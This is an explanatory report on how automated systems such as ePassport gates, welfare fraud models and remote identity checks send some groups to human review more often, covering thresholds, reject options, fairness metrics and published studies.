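# Unequal escalation: when automated systems send some groups to human review more often

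## How automated systems hand cases to people

An automated system escalates a case when it passes it to a person for a decision or a further check. Escalation is unequal when the system does this more often for members of some groups than for others. Border agencies, welfare offices, health insurers and online platforms all use escalation because they receive more cases than their staff could examine and do not want software to settle every one alone. Lawmakers tend to regard the human reviewer as a safeguard. *Unequal Uncertainty* (Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2025) finds this view in legal and policy frameworks across the United Kingdom and abroad. But people under review also have to wait, and they may have to produce documents or answer questions that others never face. If a system handles some groups' cases less accurately, or has learned from past records to score them as risky,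 the delays and extra work fall mostly on those groups, even when every reviewer reaches the right answer.

### Scores and thresholds

Most such systems reduce a case to a score and use a threshold to determine when to send it to a person. At a British airport, an ePassport gate photographs the traveller, compares features of the face with the photograph stored on the passport's chip, and scores how well the two match. If the score meets the threshold, the gate opens. Otherwise, the traveller goes to an officer at a desk.

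Someone has to choose that threshold, and a stricter one stops more impostors but also sends more rightful passport holders to the desk. *An inspection of ePassport gates* (Neal, 2022), a report by the UK's independent chief inspector of borders and immigration, found that the Home Office aimed to keep the share of travellers sent to the desk below 8%. Neal took the target as a sign that officials had built in some tolerance for false rejections. The Home Office told the inspectors that it had not changed the face-matching setting since 2013.

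Other systems use two thresholds. Canetti, Cohen and colleagues (2019), in *From Soft Classifiers to Hard Decisions*, describe a design in which a score from 0 to 1 estimates the chance that a person has some property, such as being likely to reoffend. The system answers yes above the upper threshold and no below the lower one, and hands the cases in between to a person. Some designs leave out the automatic "no". The health-insurance software in *Anterior's Approach to Fairness Evaluation of Automated Prior Authorization System* (2026) checks whether a treatment meets an insurer's rules and recommends either approval or human review.

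Computer scientists call the ability to withhold an answer a "reject option", and Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, trace the idea to work from 1970. The model makes a prediction, a second calculation rates the confidence of that prediction, and the system keeps the prediction only if the confidence clears a threshold. In the simple version set out in *Classification with Reject Option* (2025), confidence is just the largest probability that the model assigns to any of the possible answers. Sargeant and colleagues use Shannon entropy, a measure of uncertainty. For a yes-or-no question where the model gives "yes" a probability *p*, the entropy in bits is

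H(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*).

The entropy of a yes-or-no prediction is zero when the model gives one answer a probability of 1, and it peaks at 1 bit when both answers have a probability of one half. An operator who escalates every case above 0.72 bits will escalate those where the probability of "yes" is between roughly 0.2 and 0.8.

Hendrickx and colleagues identify two main causes of low confidence. In an ambiguous case, the available data do not separate the possible answers, and collecting more examples may not help if the deciding information is missing. In a novel case, the person or document differs too much from the training examples. Novelty can lead a system to escalate one group more often without anyone intending it. Neal notes, for example, that the industry developed older face-matching algorithms on European data sets with less ethnic diversity. Differences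 in how groups' scores spread around the threshold can have the same effect.

The number of cases a system escalates also depends on staffing. Leitão, Saleiro and colleagues (2022), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Decision-Making*, give the example of online shops that screen thousands of purchases a day for fraud, where analysts have time to review only a small fraction, perhaps 5%. A shop that doubled its number of analysts could escalate twice as many purchases, even if the purchases themselves stayed the same. A more elaborate method, "learning to defer", also accounts for the reviewer's accuracy, so that the system hands over cases a person is likely to handle better than the model. Its standard form doesn't account for how many cases the reviewers have time for.

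### Fallback, referral and appeal

A case can reach a person by three routes, and they differ in what sets them off and in who starts them.

Fallback is escalation that happens because the system could not reach a confident answer. An ePassport gate stays shut for a traveller whose appearance has changed since the passport photograph, or whose passport chip no longer works. *Problems with ePassport gates (eGates)*, guidance for travellers from the UK's Border Force, lists both problems, along with hats, glasses and passports still in their covers. The system starts a fallback whether or not anyone suspects the traveller of anything.

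In a referral, the system escalates a case because it scored the case as suspicious. A person who has just claimed Universal Credit, a British welfare benefit, can ask for an advance to cover bills before the first payment arrives. The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) runs each request through a model that estimates the probability of fraud. The legal magazine *Counsel* reports that the model was trained on data about past fraudulent claims and flags requests that score above a threshold. According to *Universal Credit Advances Model*, DWP's public record of the tool, an employee then reviews the information and approves or declines the request. Here too, the system starts the review without the claimant asking for one.

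An appeal is a request by the affected person for a second look at an automated decision, such as a social media user's complaint to a platform after a filter removes their post. It is the only route that the affected person starts, and it is available only after a decision has gone against them. The European Union's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to offer appeals. Users appealed 165 million moderation decisions through platforms' internal systems, and the platforms reversed 30% of them, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026). An appeal does not guarantee that a person will read the complaint. The Act requires supervision by qualified staff and prohibits purely automated decisions, but according to Verfassungsblog (2024), a forum for legal scholars, staff might meet this requirement by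 overseeing the process at a higher level.

A case does not always fit a single category. The ePassport gates also check each traveller's details against a watchlist, using a separate matching threshold. A gate may therefore stay shut for technical and security reasons, according to Dann in *Border Force letter about eGates*, and Border Force warns that it may not always be able to explain which. Its officers call all these cases referrals. The traveller may have a worn chip or a name resembling one on the watchlist, and a poor face match could mean either an old photograph or an impostor. Anyone trying to fix the problem still needs to know the cause, since a better camera does not prevent a watchlist match. A case can also take two routes in turn. For example, a DWP employee may decline an advance after a referral, and the claimant may then appeal.

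### Measuring who is escalated

Suppose an identity check serves two groups, A and B, and group A is ten times as large as group B. Most people in both groups are genuine users, meaning they are who they say they are, are entitled to what they claim, or have broken no rule. The rest are impostors. The figures below are invented and assume that reviewers never make mistakes.

| | Group A | Group B | Both groups |
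|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Genuine users | 10,000 | 1,000 | 11,000 |
| Impostors | 100 | 10 | 110 |
| Genuine users escalated | 500 | 150 | 650 |
| Impostors escalated | 80 | 8 | 88 |
| **Base rate** (impostors ÷ all cases) | 1.0% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| **Escalation rate** (escalated cases ÷ all cases) | 5.7% | 15.6% | 6.6% |
| **Wrongful escalation rate** (genuine users escalated ÷ genuine users) | 5.0% | 15.0% | 5.9% |
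| **Hit rate** (impostors escalated ÷ escalated cases) | 13.8% | 5.1% | 11.9% |
| **Catch rate** (impostors escalated ÷ impostors) | 80.0% | 80.0% | 80.0% |

A group's base rate is the share of its cases that really are problem cases, and its escalation rate is the share of its cases that the system passes to a person. The overall escalation rate of 6.6% is close to group A's rate because group A supplies ten of every eleven cases. A manager who looked only at the overall rate would miss that group B's rate is 15.6%.

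The wrongful escalation rate is the share of a group's genuine users whom the system escalates. "Wrongful" means only that the person turned out to be genuine, not that anyone acted improperly. One genuine user in twenty goes to review in group A, and three in twenty in group B. The catch rate, the share of real problem cases (here, impostors) that the system escalates, is 80% in both groups, so the additional reviews in group B don't catch a larger share of impostors.

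The hit rate is the share of escalated cases in which the reviewer confirms a problem. Reviewers find an impostor in about one of every seven cases from group A and one of every twenty from group B. Canetti and colleagues use the statistical names for these quantities. If escalation counts as a positive result, their "false positive rate" is the wrongful escalation rate and their "positive predictive value" is the hit rate. With *b* for the base rate, *c* for the catch rate and *w* for the wrongful escalation rate,

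hit rate = *cb* ÷ (*cb* + *w*(1 − *b*)).

In the table, *b* and *c* are the same for both groups, so the whole gap in hit rates comes from *w*. Different base rates can also produce a gap. If group B had the same 5% wrongful escalation rate as group A but a base rate of 5%, its hit rate would be about 46%, even though its genuine users would face the same risk of review as group A's. A gap in hit rates is therefore weak evidence by itself that wrongful escalation rates differ. People with different ideas of fairness also disagree about which of these rates should be equal.

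Operators can also obtain some of the rates much more easily than others. Ordinary records contain the number of escalated cases and the reviewers' verdicts, which is enough to calculate the escalation rate and the hit rate. For the other rates, operators need to know the truth about cases that no reviewer opened. One way to find out is to review some cases at random. DWP mixes a randomly chosen control group into its employees' work without telling them which requests the model picked, and it reports that the model is about three times as effective as the random sample at identifying fraud risk.

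### Review as protection and as burden

From 2013 to 2015, Michigan's unemployment insurance agency used software called MiDAS to identify fraud without a human reviewer, and it wrongly accused tens of thousands of people. *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* (Carr, 2024) describes claimants who lost their benefits, part of their wages and in some cases their homes. A court approved a $20 million settlement for about 3,000 of them only in January 2024.

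The Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) gives the results of the state's later review of 62,784 fraud penalties that nobody had appealed. The computer alone had settled 40,195 of the cases, and the agency reversed 85% of those findings. The other 22,589 had gone from the computer to an investigator, and the agency reversed 44% of those. In most of the reversed cases, people had received money they were not entitled to but had not meant to cheat. The gap between the two rates fits the view that a reviewer offers some protection, although the cases sent to investigators may have differed from the start, and 44% is a high reversal rate for a safeguard. Appeals had resolved only 4,955 fraud cases from the same period.

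The burden of human review is easier to overlook, because the final decision may still be correct. Canetti and colleagues point out that handing a case on can keep a defendant in jail until another hearing or put a patient through invasive tests, and that the harm may depend on a person's group. A delayed loan hurts a poor applicant more than a rich one, even if both would repay. Sargeant and colleagues note that loan applicants from groups with thin or noisy credit records go to manual review more often, wait longer and depend more on which loan officer they get. They argue that this difference in procedure can itself be a disadvantage under Britain's Equality Act, but they reject the idea that automated decisions are generally better or that delay for human review is bad in itself.

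Whether review helps a group depends on what would have happened otherwise. If the system would have refused everyone with a doubtful score, review helps the 150 genuine users escalated in group B, who would all have lost access. If a more accurate system would have let them straight through, review only burdens them. A low escalation rate may therefore be good or very bad for a group. A group with 2% of its genuine users in review and another 13% refused automatically is worse off than group B. Michigan's system likewise ruled automatically against the claimants whose cases never reached an investigator.

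A count of escalations is of little use unless we also know whom the system escalates, why, what burden this places on them, and what the result is. Public records often contain only some of this information. DWP states that approved requests flagged by its model take a median of one day longer than those approved automatically, but it withholds how widely it uses the model. The Home Office gave Neal's inspectors a target for referrals at the gates, but no document showing how often the gates, at their current setting, turned away a passport's rightful holder.

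## Why one threshold escalates some groups more

Fallback can send one group to review more often even when the system applies the same threshold to everyone and holds no record of anyone's group. Researchers also call the reject option selective classification, and say a model abstains when it withholds an answer. Coverage is the share of cases the model answers, and selective accuracy is the share of those answers that are correct. If every abstention goes to a person, coverage and the escalation rate add to 100%. A higher threshold lowers coverage, and operators accept the extra reviews because they expect selective accuracy to rise. Both figures can differ between groups, so a system with good averages may still make one group wait more often, give it worse answers, or both.

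### Two score curves and one threshold

Suppose an identity check gives each person a match score and escalates anyone who scores below the threshold. Genuine users in group A score 0.80 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.10. Genuine users in group B score 0.72 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.12. These figures are invented, and they assume that each group's scores follow a bell curve (a normal distribution). For a threshold *t*, a group average *m* and a standard deviation *s*,

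wrongful escalation rate = Φ((*t* − *m*) ÷ *s*),

where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a value. A threshold of 0.60 is two standard deviations below group A's average but only one below group B's. The check therefore escalates 2.3% of genuine users in group A and 15.9% in group B.

| Threshold | Group A escalated | Group B escalated | Ratio (B ÷ A) | Gap (percentage points) |
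|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.50 | 0.1% | 3.3% | 24.7 | 3.2 |
| 0.60 | 2.3% | 15.9% | 7.0 | 13.6 |
| 0.65 | 6.7% | 28.0% | 4.2 | 21.3 |
| 0.70 | 15.9% | 43.4% | 2.7 | 27.5 |

As the threshold rises through this range, the ratio between the groups falls while the gap in percentage points grows. An operator who raised the threshold from 0.60 to 0.65 could truthfully report that the ratio had dropped from 7.0 to 4.2, but the change would also send another 12.1% of group B's genuine users to review, compared with another 4.4% of group A's. Seeing only the ratio or only the gap could lead someone to the wrong conclusion about whether the change had helped group B.

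The averages differ by only 0.08, and most people in both groups score well above 0.60. The ratio is large because the threshold falls in the lower tails of the curves, where a small shift greatly changes how many people score below it. At 0.60, the check would escalate 11.5% of group B's genuine users if the group differed from group A only in its lower average, and 4.8% if it differed only in its wider spread. Noisier scores can therefore raise a group's escalation rate even when its average score is the same.

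### What lowers a group's scores or makes them noisier

A blurred photograph or a badly transcribed name gives a model less information. In *Who Gets Counted?*, Pipal, Wack and Vogel (2026) measured the effect of missing information by asking language models to infer people's race or gender from their names. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic, gave a usable answer about race for 53.8% of North Carolina voters when it received their full names, 28.8% when it received only surnames, and 9.9% when it received only first names. Its accuracy on the names it labelled stayed near 90% throughout, so the effect of losing information was almost entirely that the model abstained more often.

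The way a system records text can also remove information. Pinyin, the standard spelling of Chinese in Roman letters, drops the characters, and men and women share many of the resulting names. In a test of 10,000 Pinyin names, Haiku classified the gender of 91.8% as "Unknown", and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash did so for 71.6%. Pipal and colleagues deliberately included many ambiguous names, so these rates would not apply to Chinese people in general.

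Little training data has a similar effect. If 80% of a lender's 10,000 past borrowers from one group repaid, the lender can estimate that group's repayment rate to within about 0.8 percentage points. With only 50 borrowers, the margin is about 11 points. If the confidence score reflects this uncertainty, members of the smaller group will fall below the threshold more often. *Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* (2026) warns that abstention based on confidence falls disproportionately on small subgroups. Past discrimination may partly explain the thin credit records that Sargeant and colleagues describe.

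A model may also rely on a spurious correlation, in which a feature often appears with the right answer in the training data but isn't a reliable sign of it. For example, doctors often treat fluid around the lung with a chest tube, so a model that reads X-rays can learn to look for the tube. When a patient has the fluid but no tube, the evidence conflicts, and the model may produce a score near the threshold or a wrong answer with high confidence.

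Sometimes a system escalates a group more often because its model is less confident about that group's cases than its accuracy justifies. A model is well calibrated if outcomes to which it gives an 80% chance occur 80% of the time. Sargeant and colleagues point out that a model can be well calibrated for the whole population and badly calibrated within a group. Suppose a model is right about 95% of a group's cases but gives each a confidence of only 75%. With a threshold of 80%, the system would escalate all of them, although the model would have decided most of them correctly. Better calibration would avoid those reviews without any new data.

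*What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) divides the shortfall of real systems into noise in the task, the limits of the model, poor ranking of cases by confidence, too little data, and changes after deployment. Separating these sources lets developers work on whichever matters most. The paper also warns of "strategic abstention", in which an institution uses uncertainty as a pretext to defer decisions on people it would rather not serve.

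The make-up of a group can also create or reverse a gap. *Tilted Mondrian* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) shows this for the number of possible answers a model leaves open, and the same arithmetic applies to escalation rates. For example, a check might escalate 4% of group A and 3% of group B among people with new documents, and 20% and 18% among people with old ones. If 90% of group A but only 40% of group B have new documents, the overall rates are 5.6% and 12.0%. Group B goes to review more than twice as often, even though its escalation rate is slightly lower for each kind of document. In this case, replacing old documents would help group B more than retraining the model.

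### What abstaining does to the remaining answers

Operators who accept more human reviews expect the automated answers to be more accurate. Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, tested whether every group gets that benefit. They trained standard image and text models on five public datasets with known spurious correlations, then raised the confidence threshold step by step. The "worst group" in each dataset is the one with the lowest accuracy when the model answers every case.

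| Dataset | Task | Misleading feature | Worst group's accuracy as abstentions rose |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | Hair colour in photographs of celebrities | Gender | Fell |
| Waterbirds | Waterbird or landbird | Background of the picture | Mixed |
| CheXpert-device | Fluid around the lung in X-rays | Chest tube or other device | Mixed |
| CivilComments | Toxic online comments | Mention of Christianity | Mixed |
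| MultiNLI | How one sentence relates logically to another | Negation words | Rose slowly |

Average accuracy improved on all five datasets. On MultiNLI, as coverage fell from 100% to 50%, the worst group's accuracy rose from 65% to 75% and the next-worst group's rose from 77% to 95%, so the gap between them grew from 12 points to 20. Jones and colleagues also calculated that the worst groups would have done better if the same numbers of right and wrong answers had been distributed across cases without regard to group.

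Each of these groups is defined by both the correct answer and a misleading feature, so the groups don't correspond to whole demographic groups. In CelebA, for example, models usually do worst on blond men, who appear in only 1,387 of the 162,770 training photographs. The results apply to people for whom a model's shortcut fails, and some demographic groups may include more of these people than others.

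Jones and colleagues explain the pattern with a quantity called the margin. A case's margin is the model's confidence if the answer is right, and minus the confidence if the answer is wrong. A confident mistake therefore has a large negative margin. A threshold τ removes every case with a margin between −τ and τ, which leaves confident right answers on one side and confident wrong answers on the other. If *F*(*x*) is the share of a group's cases with a margin below *x*,

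selective accuracy = (1 − *F*(τ)) ÷ (*F*(−τ) + 1 − *F*(τ)).

Suppose one group's margins follow a bell curve with an average of 1 and a standard deviation of 1. If the model answers every case, it gets about 84% of this group's cases right. With a threshold of 1, it answers 52% of the cases and gets 96% of those right. Suppose a second group's margins have the same spread but an average of −0.25. If the model answers every case, it gets about 40% of this group's cases right. With the same threshold, it answers 33% of the cases and gets 32% of those right, because abstaining removes about 74% of the right answers for this group but only about 62% of the wrong ones.

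Jones and colleagues prove a general version of this result for symmetric margin distributions whose shape meets a condition that bell curves satisfy. Raising the threshold increases a group's accuracy if it starts above 50% and decreases it if it starts below 50%. In CelebA, the worst group started below 50%.

The harm was avoidable. Jones and colleagues also trained models with group DRO (distributionally robust optimisation), which minimises the error of whichever group has the highest error. These models had similar accuracy across groups before abstaining, and abstaining then generally improved every group's accuracy. The method needs group labels during training, which many operators don't have. The study measured the quality of the automated answers but left the downsides of abstention to future work, so it doesn't show how much harm the extra reviews do.

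### A guarantee for every group's accuracy

Lee, Bu and colleagues (2021), in *Fair Selective Classification Via Sufficiency*, looked for a condition under which a higher threshold would never make the answers worse for any group. Their condition, sufficiency, concerns the features *z* that a model extracts from a case. If *Y* is the true answer and *D* is the person's group, then for any two groups *a* and *b*,

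P(*Y* = 1 | *z*, *D* = *a*) = P(*Y* = 1 | *z*, *D* = *b*).

The condition means that once we know the features the model has extracted, also knowing the person's group doesn't help us predict the answer. A model that meets this condition can produce scores that are well calibrated within every group, so a score of 0.8 means an 80% chance of "yes" whichever group the person belongs to.

Lee and colleagues prove that, with such scores, raising the threshold increases each group's selective accuracy and its precision, the share of "yes" answers that are correct. Because a given level of confidence means the same thing for every group, a higher threshold removes the answers with the lowest real chance of being right, so the average quality of the rest goes up.

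Lee and colleagues approximate sufficiency by training a separate predictor for each group on top of shared features. They then adjust the features until a person's own group predictor does no better than one chosen at random. The version submitted for review reports a test on US census data, in which a model predicted income and the groups were the two sexes. The researchers created a bias by deleting all but 50 of the high earners of one sex. They then measured the area between the two groups' precision curves across all levels of coverage, where zero means no difference. The area was 0.220 with standard training, 0.116 with group DRO and 0.021 with the sufficiency method. Overall accuracy, measured as the area under its own curve, fell from 0.931 to 0.887. On CelebA, by contrast, the method narrowed the precision gap and raised overall accuracy. *Selective Regression Under Fairness Criteria*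 (2021) later extended the guarantee to models that predict numbers.

The guarantee doesn't cover escalation rates. Suppose a model gives every case in group A a score of 0.95 and every case in group B a score of 0.75, and both scores are perfectly calibrated. A threshold of 0.80 sends all of group B to review and none of group A. The model meets Lee and colleagues' condition, but everyone in group B has to wait for review. Equal escalation would need a separate constraint on the algorithm.

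### Confident errors that never reach a reviewer

A low escalation rate can also indicate a problem. The system decides which cases to escalate based on the model's confidence, so if the model is confidently wrong about a group, too few of that group's cases are escalated. The people it misjudges most may then be the least likely to reach a reviewer. In an identity check, such an error can let an impostor pass as a genuine user. In a benefits system that automatically refuses high-risk claims, it can deny a genuine claimant the money, and an appeal may be the only way to reach a person.

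*Socio-Conformal Calibration in Complex Survey Data* (Rafe and Das, 2026) describes a model that predicted which of five answers Americans would give to a survey question about the effects of AI. Across 12 groups defined by race and education, the model's average confidence ranged only from about 0.56 to 0.58, while its accuracy ranged from 0.44 to 0.55. Confidence exceeded accuracy by 0.017 in the best-calibrated group and by 0.116 among Hispanic college graduates. Nobody used this model to make decisions about people, but if the spread of confidence was also similar across groups, a single threshold would escalate all 12 at nearly the same rate. An audit of escalation rates would then show little difference between groups, even though the model was much less accurate for some than for others.

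A single threshold can also miss more of one group in medical screening. In *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening*, Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and colleagues (2026) trained models on a US health survey of 442,067 people to detect who had already had a heart attack. With one threshold for everyone, their main model flagged 89.0% of the men who had had a heart attack but only 75.4% of the women. If a flag led to a doctor's review, the system would miss about one in four of these women and one in nine of these men. The problem here is the low detection rate for women, and escalating fewer women would make it worse.

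Ordinary records are unlikely to show these errors unless the operator also has a random sample of cases reviewed, as DWP does. Without such checks, a model trained on reviewers' verdicts will have no record of these errors.

### Newer methods and language models

Work from 2025 and 2026 shows that unequal abstention persists in newer systems, including language models, though not in every system or for every group. Much of this work uses conformal prediction, a method that returns a set of possible answers instead of a single one. *Conformal Prediction Sets Can Cause Disparate Impact* (Cresswell, Kumar and colleagues, 2024) describes the method. The developer takes cases with known answers, scores how badly each true answer fits the model's prediction, and finds the cut-off that about 90% of those scores fall below. For a new case, the system returns every answer that scores below the cut-off.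 This set should include the right answer about 90% of the time on average. Researchers call this share "coverage", a term they also use for the share of cases a model answers, so this report calls it the "inclusion rate".

Under a natural escalation rule for conformal prediction, the system acts if the prediction set holds one answer and calls a person otherwise. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Procedure*, credit Tasar (2025) with a fairness measure for this rule, the "deferral gap", defined as the difference between groups' escalation rates.

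Bin Tareaf and colleagues applied the method to the heart-attack question, where the system deferred if its set contained both "yes" and "no". It deferred 3.5% of people aged 18 to 39 and 58.6% of those aged 60 or over. Even when it gave an older person a single answer, that answer was wrong 44% of the time.

The researchers then set separate cut-offs for groups defined by sex and age. This raised the inclusion rate for older people to the 90% target, but it also increased their deferral rate to 71.2%. A set with both answers always includes the right one, so the 10% of misses must all fall among the 28.8% of older people whom the system did not defer. About a third of that group would not get the right answer.

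Cresswell and colleagues explain that the two goals conflict because, with a fixed model and scoring rule, the only way to raise the inclusion rate for a harder group is to add more answers to its sets. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) describes the same tension in question-answering models. Its method keeps every group's error rate within a common limit, so the model answers fewer questions from a group with a persistently high error rate. The paper advises operators to monitor how often each group gets an answer as well as its error rate.

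Separate cut-offs can also fail to narrow the gap between groups when the groups are small. Rafe and Das had, on average, only 45 Black college graduates from which to set that group's cut-off. Across all 12 groups, separate cut-offs widened the gap between the highest and lowest inclusion rates from 13.5 to 14.7 percentage points for their strongest model.

Language models abstain for reasons besides uncertainty. In the North Carolina study, Pipal and colleagues compared the models' answers with voters' self-reported race. Haiku gave no usable label for 75.0% of Black voters, 67.5% of White voters, 29.4% of Asian voters and 18.2% of Hispanic voters. The high rate for White voters shows that abstention does not affect only minorities. Many names don't distinguish Black from White Americans, and a standard surname-only tool labelled 82.0% of the Black voters as White.

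When Haiku did give a label, it was also least accurate for Black voters. It was right 67.2% of the time, compared with 94.4% for Hispanic voters and 88.9% for Asian voters. A fallback system built on this model would send most Black voters to human review and misclassify about a third of the rest.

Some of Haiku's missing labels were refusals to classify a person's race, which Pipal and colleagues attribute partly to safety training. Haiku answered "Unknown" more often for older Black voters and refused more often for younger ones. One wording of the request produced refusals for 99% of names. Adding the voter's county reduced the share of voters Haiku labelled to 31.1%, even though the county makes a name more informative. This may be because the request looked more like a question about an identifiable person. Gemini labelled 90.7% of the same voters and the open-weight model Qwen 2.5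 7B labelled 95.6%, but both were less accurate than Haiku on the names they labelled. An operator could therefore change which groups go to review by choosing another model or rewording an instruction.

A model can be equally accurate for two groups but more confident about one of them. *Is Your Model Fairly Certain?* (2025) gives an example from Falcon-40B-Instruct, an older language model. The model read two versions of a sentence in which a physician praises a nurse for "her" or "his" quick response, and had to identify who the pronoun referred to. It correctly chose the nurse both times, with a probability of 94.0% for "her" and 83.4% for "his". A threshold of 90% would escalate only the sentence about the male nurse. This is only one example, but a test of accuracy alone would not detect the difference.

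*Knowing When to Defer* (2025) tested three models that predict whether school pupils will answer a question correctly, with thresholds set so that the models abstained on about 20% of cases. The models abstained about equally often for female pupils, male pupils and those of unspecified gender (19–22%), but the rates rose from 15–18% among younger pupils to 22–29% among older ones. The researchers did not consider this unfair, because they found no group with more abstentions than the difficulty of its cases would explain.

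## Identity checks that fall back to a person

People who claim a benefit or open a tax account online usually have to prove who they are. Software does most of these checks by comparing a photograph of an identity document with a picture of the applicant's face. Applicants who can't get through the software check go to a human reviewer, often on a video call. This fallback is common. By April 2022, one American company, ID.me, had verified more than 4.3 million people by video.

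### The steps of a remote check

NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025), the standards that US federal agencies follow, divide an identity check into three parts. The provider works out which person the applicant claims to be, confirms that the documents and details are genuine, and then confirms that they belong to the applicant. On a phone, the check becomes a series of steps, and a legitimate user can fail any of them.

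| Step | What the software does | Why a genuine user may fail |
|---|---|---|
| Photograph of the document | Captures an image of a licence or passport | Glare, blur or a poor camera |
| Document validation | Looks for signs of forgery and compares the barcode with the printed text | A damaged or expired card |
| Records check | Compares the applicant's details with official, financial or telephone records | A recent move, a new surname or no credit history |
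| Selfie | Captures an image of the face | Bad lighting or trouble using the camera |
| Liveness test | Looks for signs that the face is a photograph, mask or deepfake | The software mistakes a real face for a fake |
| Face match | Compares the selfie with the photograph on the document | A changed appearance, or software that works less well on some faces |

An applicant who fails the check may be able to try again. After that, the provider may offer a video call with a "trusted referee", a trained reviewer who can accept other evidence when someone can't meet the usual requirements. Some agencies also let people visit an office or shop.

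Applicants who fall back to a person may have to produce more documents. In a letter to Congress, ID.me (2022) said that its automated route requires one strong document, such as a driving licence, and fills in the rest from financial and telephone records. On the video call, the applicant must show either two strong documents or one strong and two weaker ones. People whose records are too thin for the automated route may therefore need documents that other applicants do not.

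As part of the same check, ID.me also compares new selfies with those of existing users to find people trying to claim several identities. ID.me says this sends about 8 in every 10,000 users to a reviewer, far fewer than fall back.

### Rejections by group in the GSA study

The US General Services Administration (GSA) runs Login.gov, a sign-in service for government websites, and wanted to know whether remote identity checks reject some groups more than others. It recruited 3,991 people between August 2023 and April 2024 to try five commercial products. Fatima, Schuckers and colleagues (2024) analysed the results in *A large-scale study of performance and equity of commercial remote identity verification*.

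Participants photographed their identity cards and faces with their own phones. They repeated this for each product, in random order, and did not learn whether they had passed. Most earlier studies had run face-matching algorithms on stored photographs, while the GSA study covered the document, the selfie, the liveness test and the face match together. It therefore also counted people whose faces would have matched but who failed at another step.

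The researchers measured how often each product rejected genuine users. They call this the "false negative rate" because they treat acceptance as the positive result. This rate would equal the wrongful escalation rate if every rejected user went straight to a person.

To compare groups, the researchers used 13 categories: five for race or ethnicity, two for gender, three for age and three for skin tone. With that many comparisons, at least one category may look unusual by chance. The researchers allowed for this with a bootstrap, a method that estimates the effect of chance by drawing new samples from the original data:

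1. They drew participants at random from the original sample, allowing the same person to appear more than once, until the new sample was as large as the original.
2. They calculated every category's rejection rate in the new sample and recorded the largest change from the original rates.
3. They repeated this 1,000 times and chose a margin *M* that 97.5% of the recorded changes did not exceed.

The researchers called a product inequitable if any category's rejection rate fell outside the range from *r* − *M* to *r* + *M*, where *r* is the product's overall rejection rate. The products appear under code names.

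| Product | Genuine users rejected | Margin (percentage points) | Bounds | Categories outside the bounds |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---|
| Marmot | 10.5% | 4.5 | 6.0–15.0% | None |
| Badger | 14.3% | 7.9 | 6.4–22.2% | None |
| Wombat | 14.6% | 4.9 | 9.7–19.5% | Asian American and Pacific Islander (fewer rejections) |
| Dingo | 15.8% | 5.5 | 10.3–21.3% | Black, and the darkest skin tones (more rejections) |
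| Hedgehog | 53.1% | 8.2 | 44.9–61.3% | None |

Dingo rejected more than 21.3% of Black participants, compared with 15.8% of participants overall. Its rejection rate also exceeded the upper bound for people who placed their skin in the four darkest shades of a ten-shade scale. Biometric Update's *GSA equity test shows selfie biometrics effective if you pick the right vendor* names Marmot and Badger as the two products with similar results across all groups. Hedgehog also stayed within its bounds in every category, but it rejected more than half of all genuine users.

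A product within its bounds could still treat groups differently. Marmot could have rejected 15% of one group, a rate over 40% higher than its overall rate, without the researchers calling it inequitable. Badger's bounds were even wider. Fatima and colleagues note that only 576 participants were in the darkest skin-tone category, and that Badger, Wombat and Hedgehog came close to their upper bounds in that category. The study gives good evidence of a problem with Dingo, but it doesn't show that Marmot and Badger reject all groups equally.

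The rejection rates may also be too low. The analysis excluded people who quit before trying all five products, and they may have had more trouble with the technology. But real applicants can often retake a bad photograph, so some of these rejections would not lead to a video call.

The published results don't separate the steps, so Dingo's higher rejection rate for Black participants could come from the face match, the liveness test, the camera or something else. GSA promised in *Equity Study reaches 4000 participants* to examine each step and the effect of different phones. *GSA testing finds variations in the accuracy of digital ID verification tech* (Nextgov/FCW, 2024) called the results preliminary and reported that GSA expected to release the final, peer-reviewed report in 2025. The preliminary paper appeared at a biometrics conference in 2024, and *IDSPACE* (2026), a paper about generating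 test documents for identity checks, still cites that version.

### Who ends up on the video call

ID.me checked identities for many state unemployment agencies during the COVID-19 pandemic. Two committees of the US House of Representatives investigated the company. The Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Crisis' *Chairs Clyburn, Maloney Release Evidence Facial Recognition Company ID.me Downplayed Excessive Wait* (2022) reports their finding that 10–15% of users could not verify their identities automatically and had to join a video call with ID.me's staff.

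ID.me's account suggests that other steps mattered more than facial recognition, which the committees blamed for these cases. The company applied the 10–15% figure to its whole automated route, including the records check. Its list of people likely to need a video call includes young adults, Americans living abroad, people without a credit history and people who have recently changed their names. A more accurate face matcher would do little to help most of them.

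Later data point the same way. *Closing the Digital Verification Divide* (Mandel, 2024), a paper for the Progressive Policy Institute (a US think tank), used ID.me's records of 66 million verification attempts since 2018. The records held no personal details beyond a ZIP code (US postal code) and the result, so Mandel combined them with census data on each area.

| Median income in the ZIP code | Applicants who used a video referee |
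|---|---:|
| Highest band ($200,000 or more) | 13% |
| $50,000–60,000 | 18% |
| $30,000–35,000 | 26% |
| Lowest-income areas | Up to 60% |

About 99% of people in rich areas passed the face match, compared with about 98% in poor areas. So few failures can't account for most of the video calls, or for the steep rise in calls in poorer areas. Mandel points instead to missing paperwork, because people on low incomes are less likely to have a mortgage, a passport or a bank account.

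Mandel also compared areas by race and concluded that the face match showed little bias. The pass rate was 98.6% in areas with the smallest share of Black residents and 98.0% in those with the largest. The failure rate therefore rose from 1.4% to 2.0%, a gap of only 0.6 percentage points but a relative increase of more than 40%. Area averages can also hide larger differences between residents.

These figures are the closest to a published fallback rate by group, but ID.me supplied the data and sells the service that Mandel recommends. Some agencies also let people choose a video call from the start, so not everyone who used a referee had failed the automated check. The pattern by income is still strong, and it fits the company's explanation of who needs a referee.

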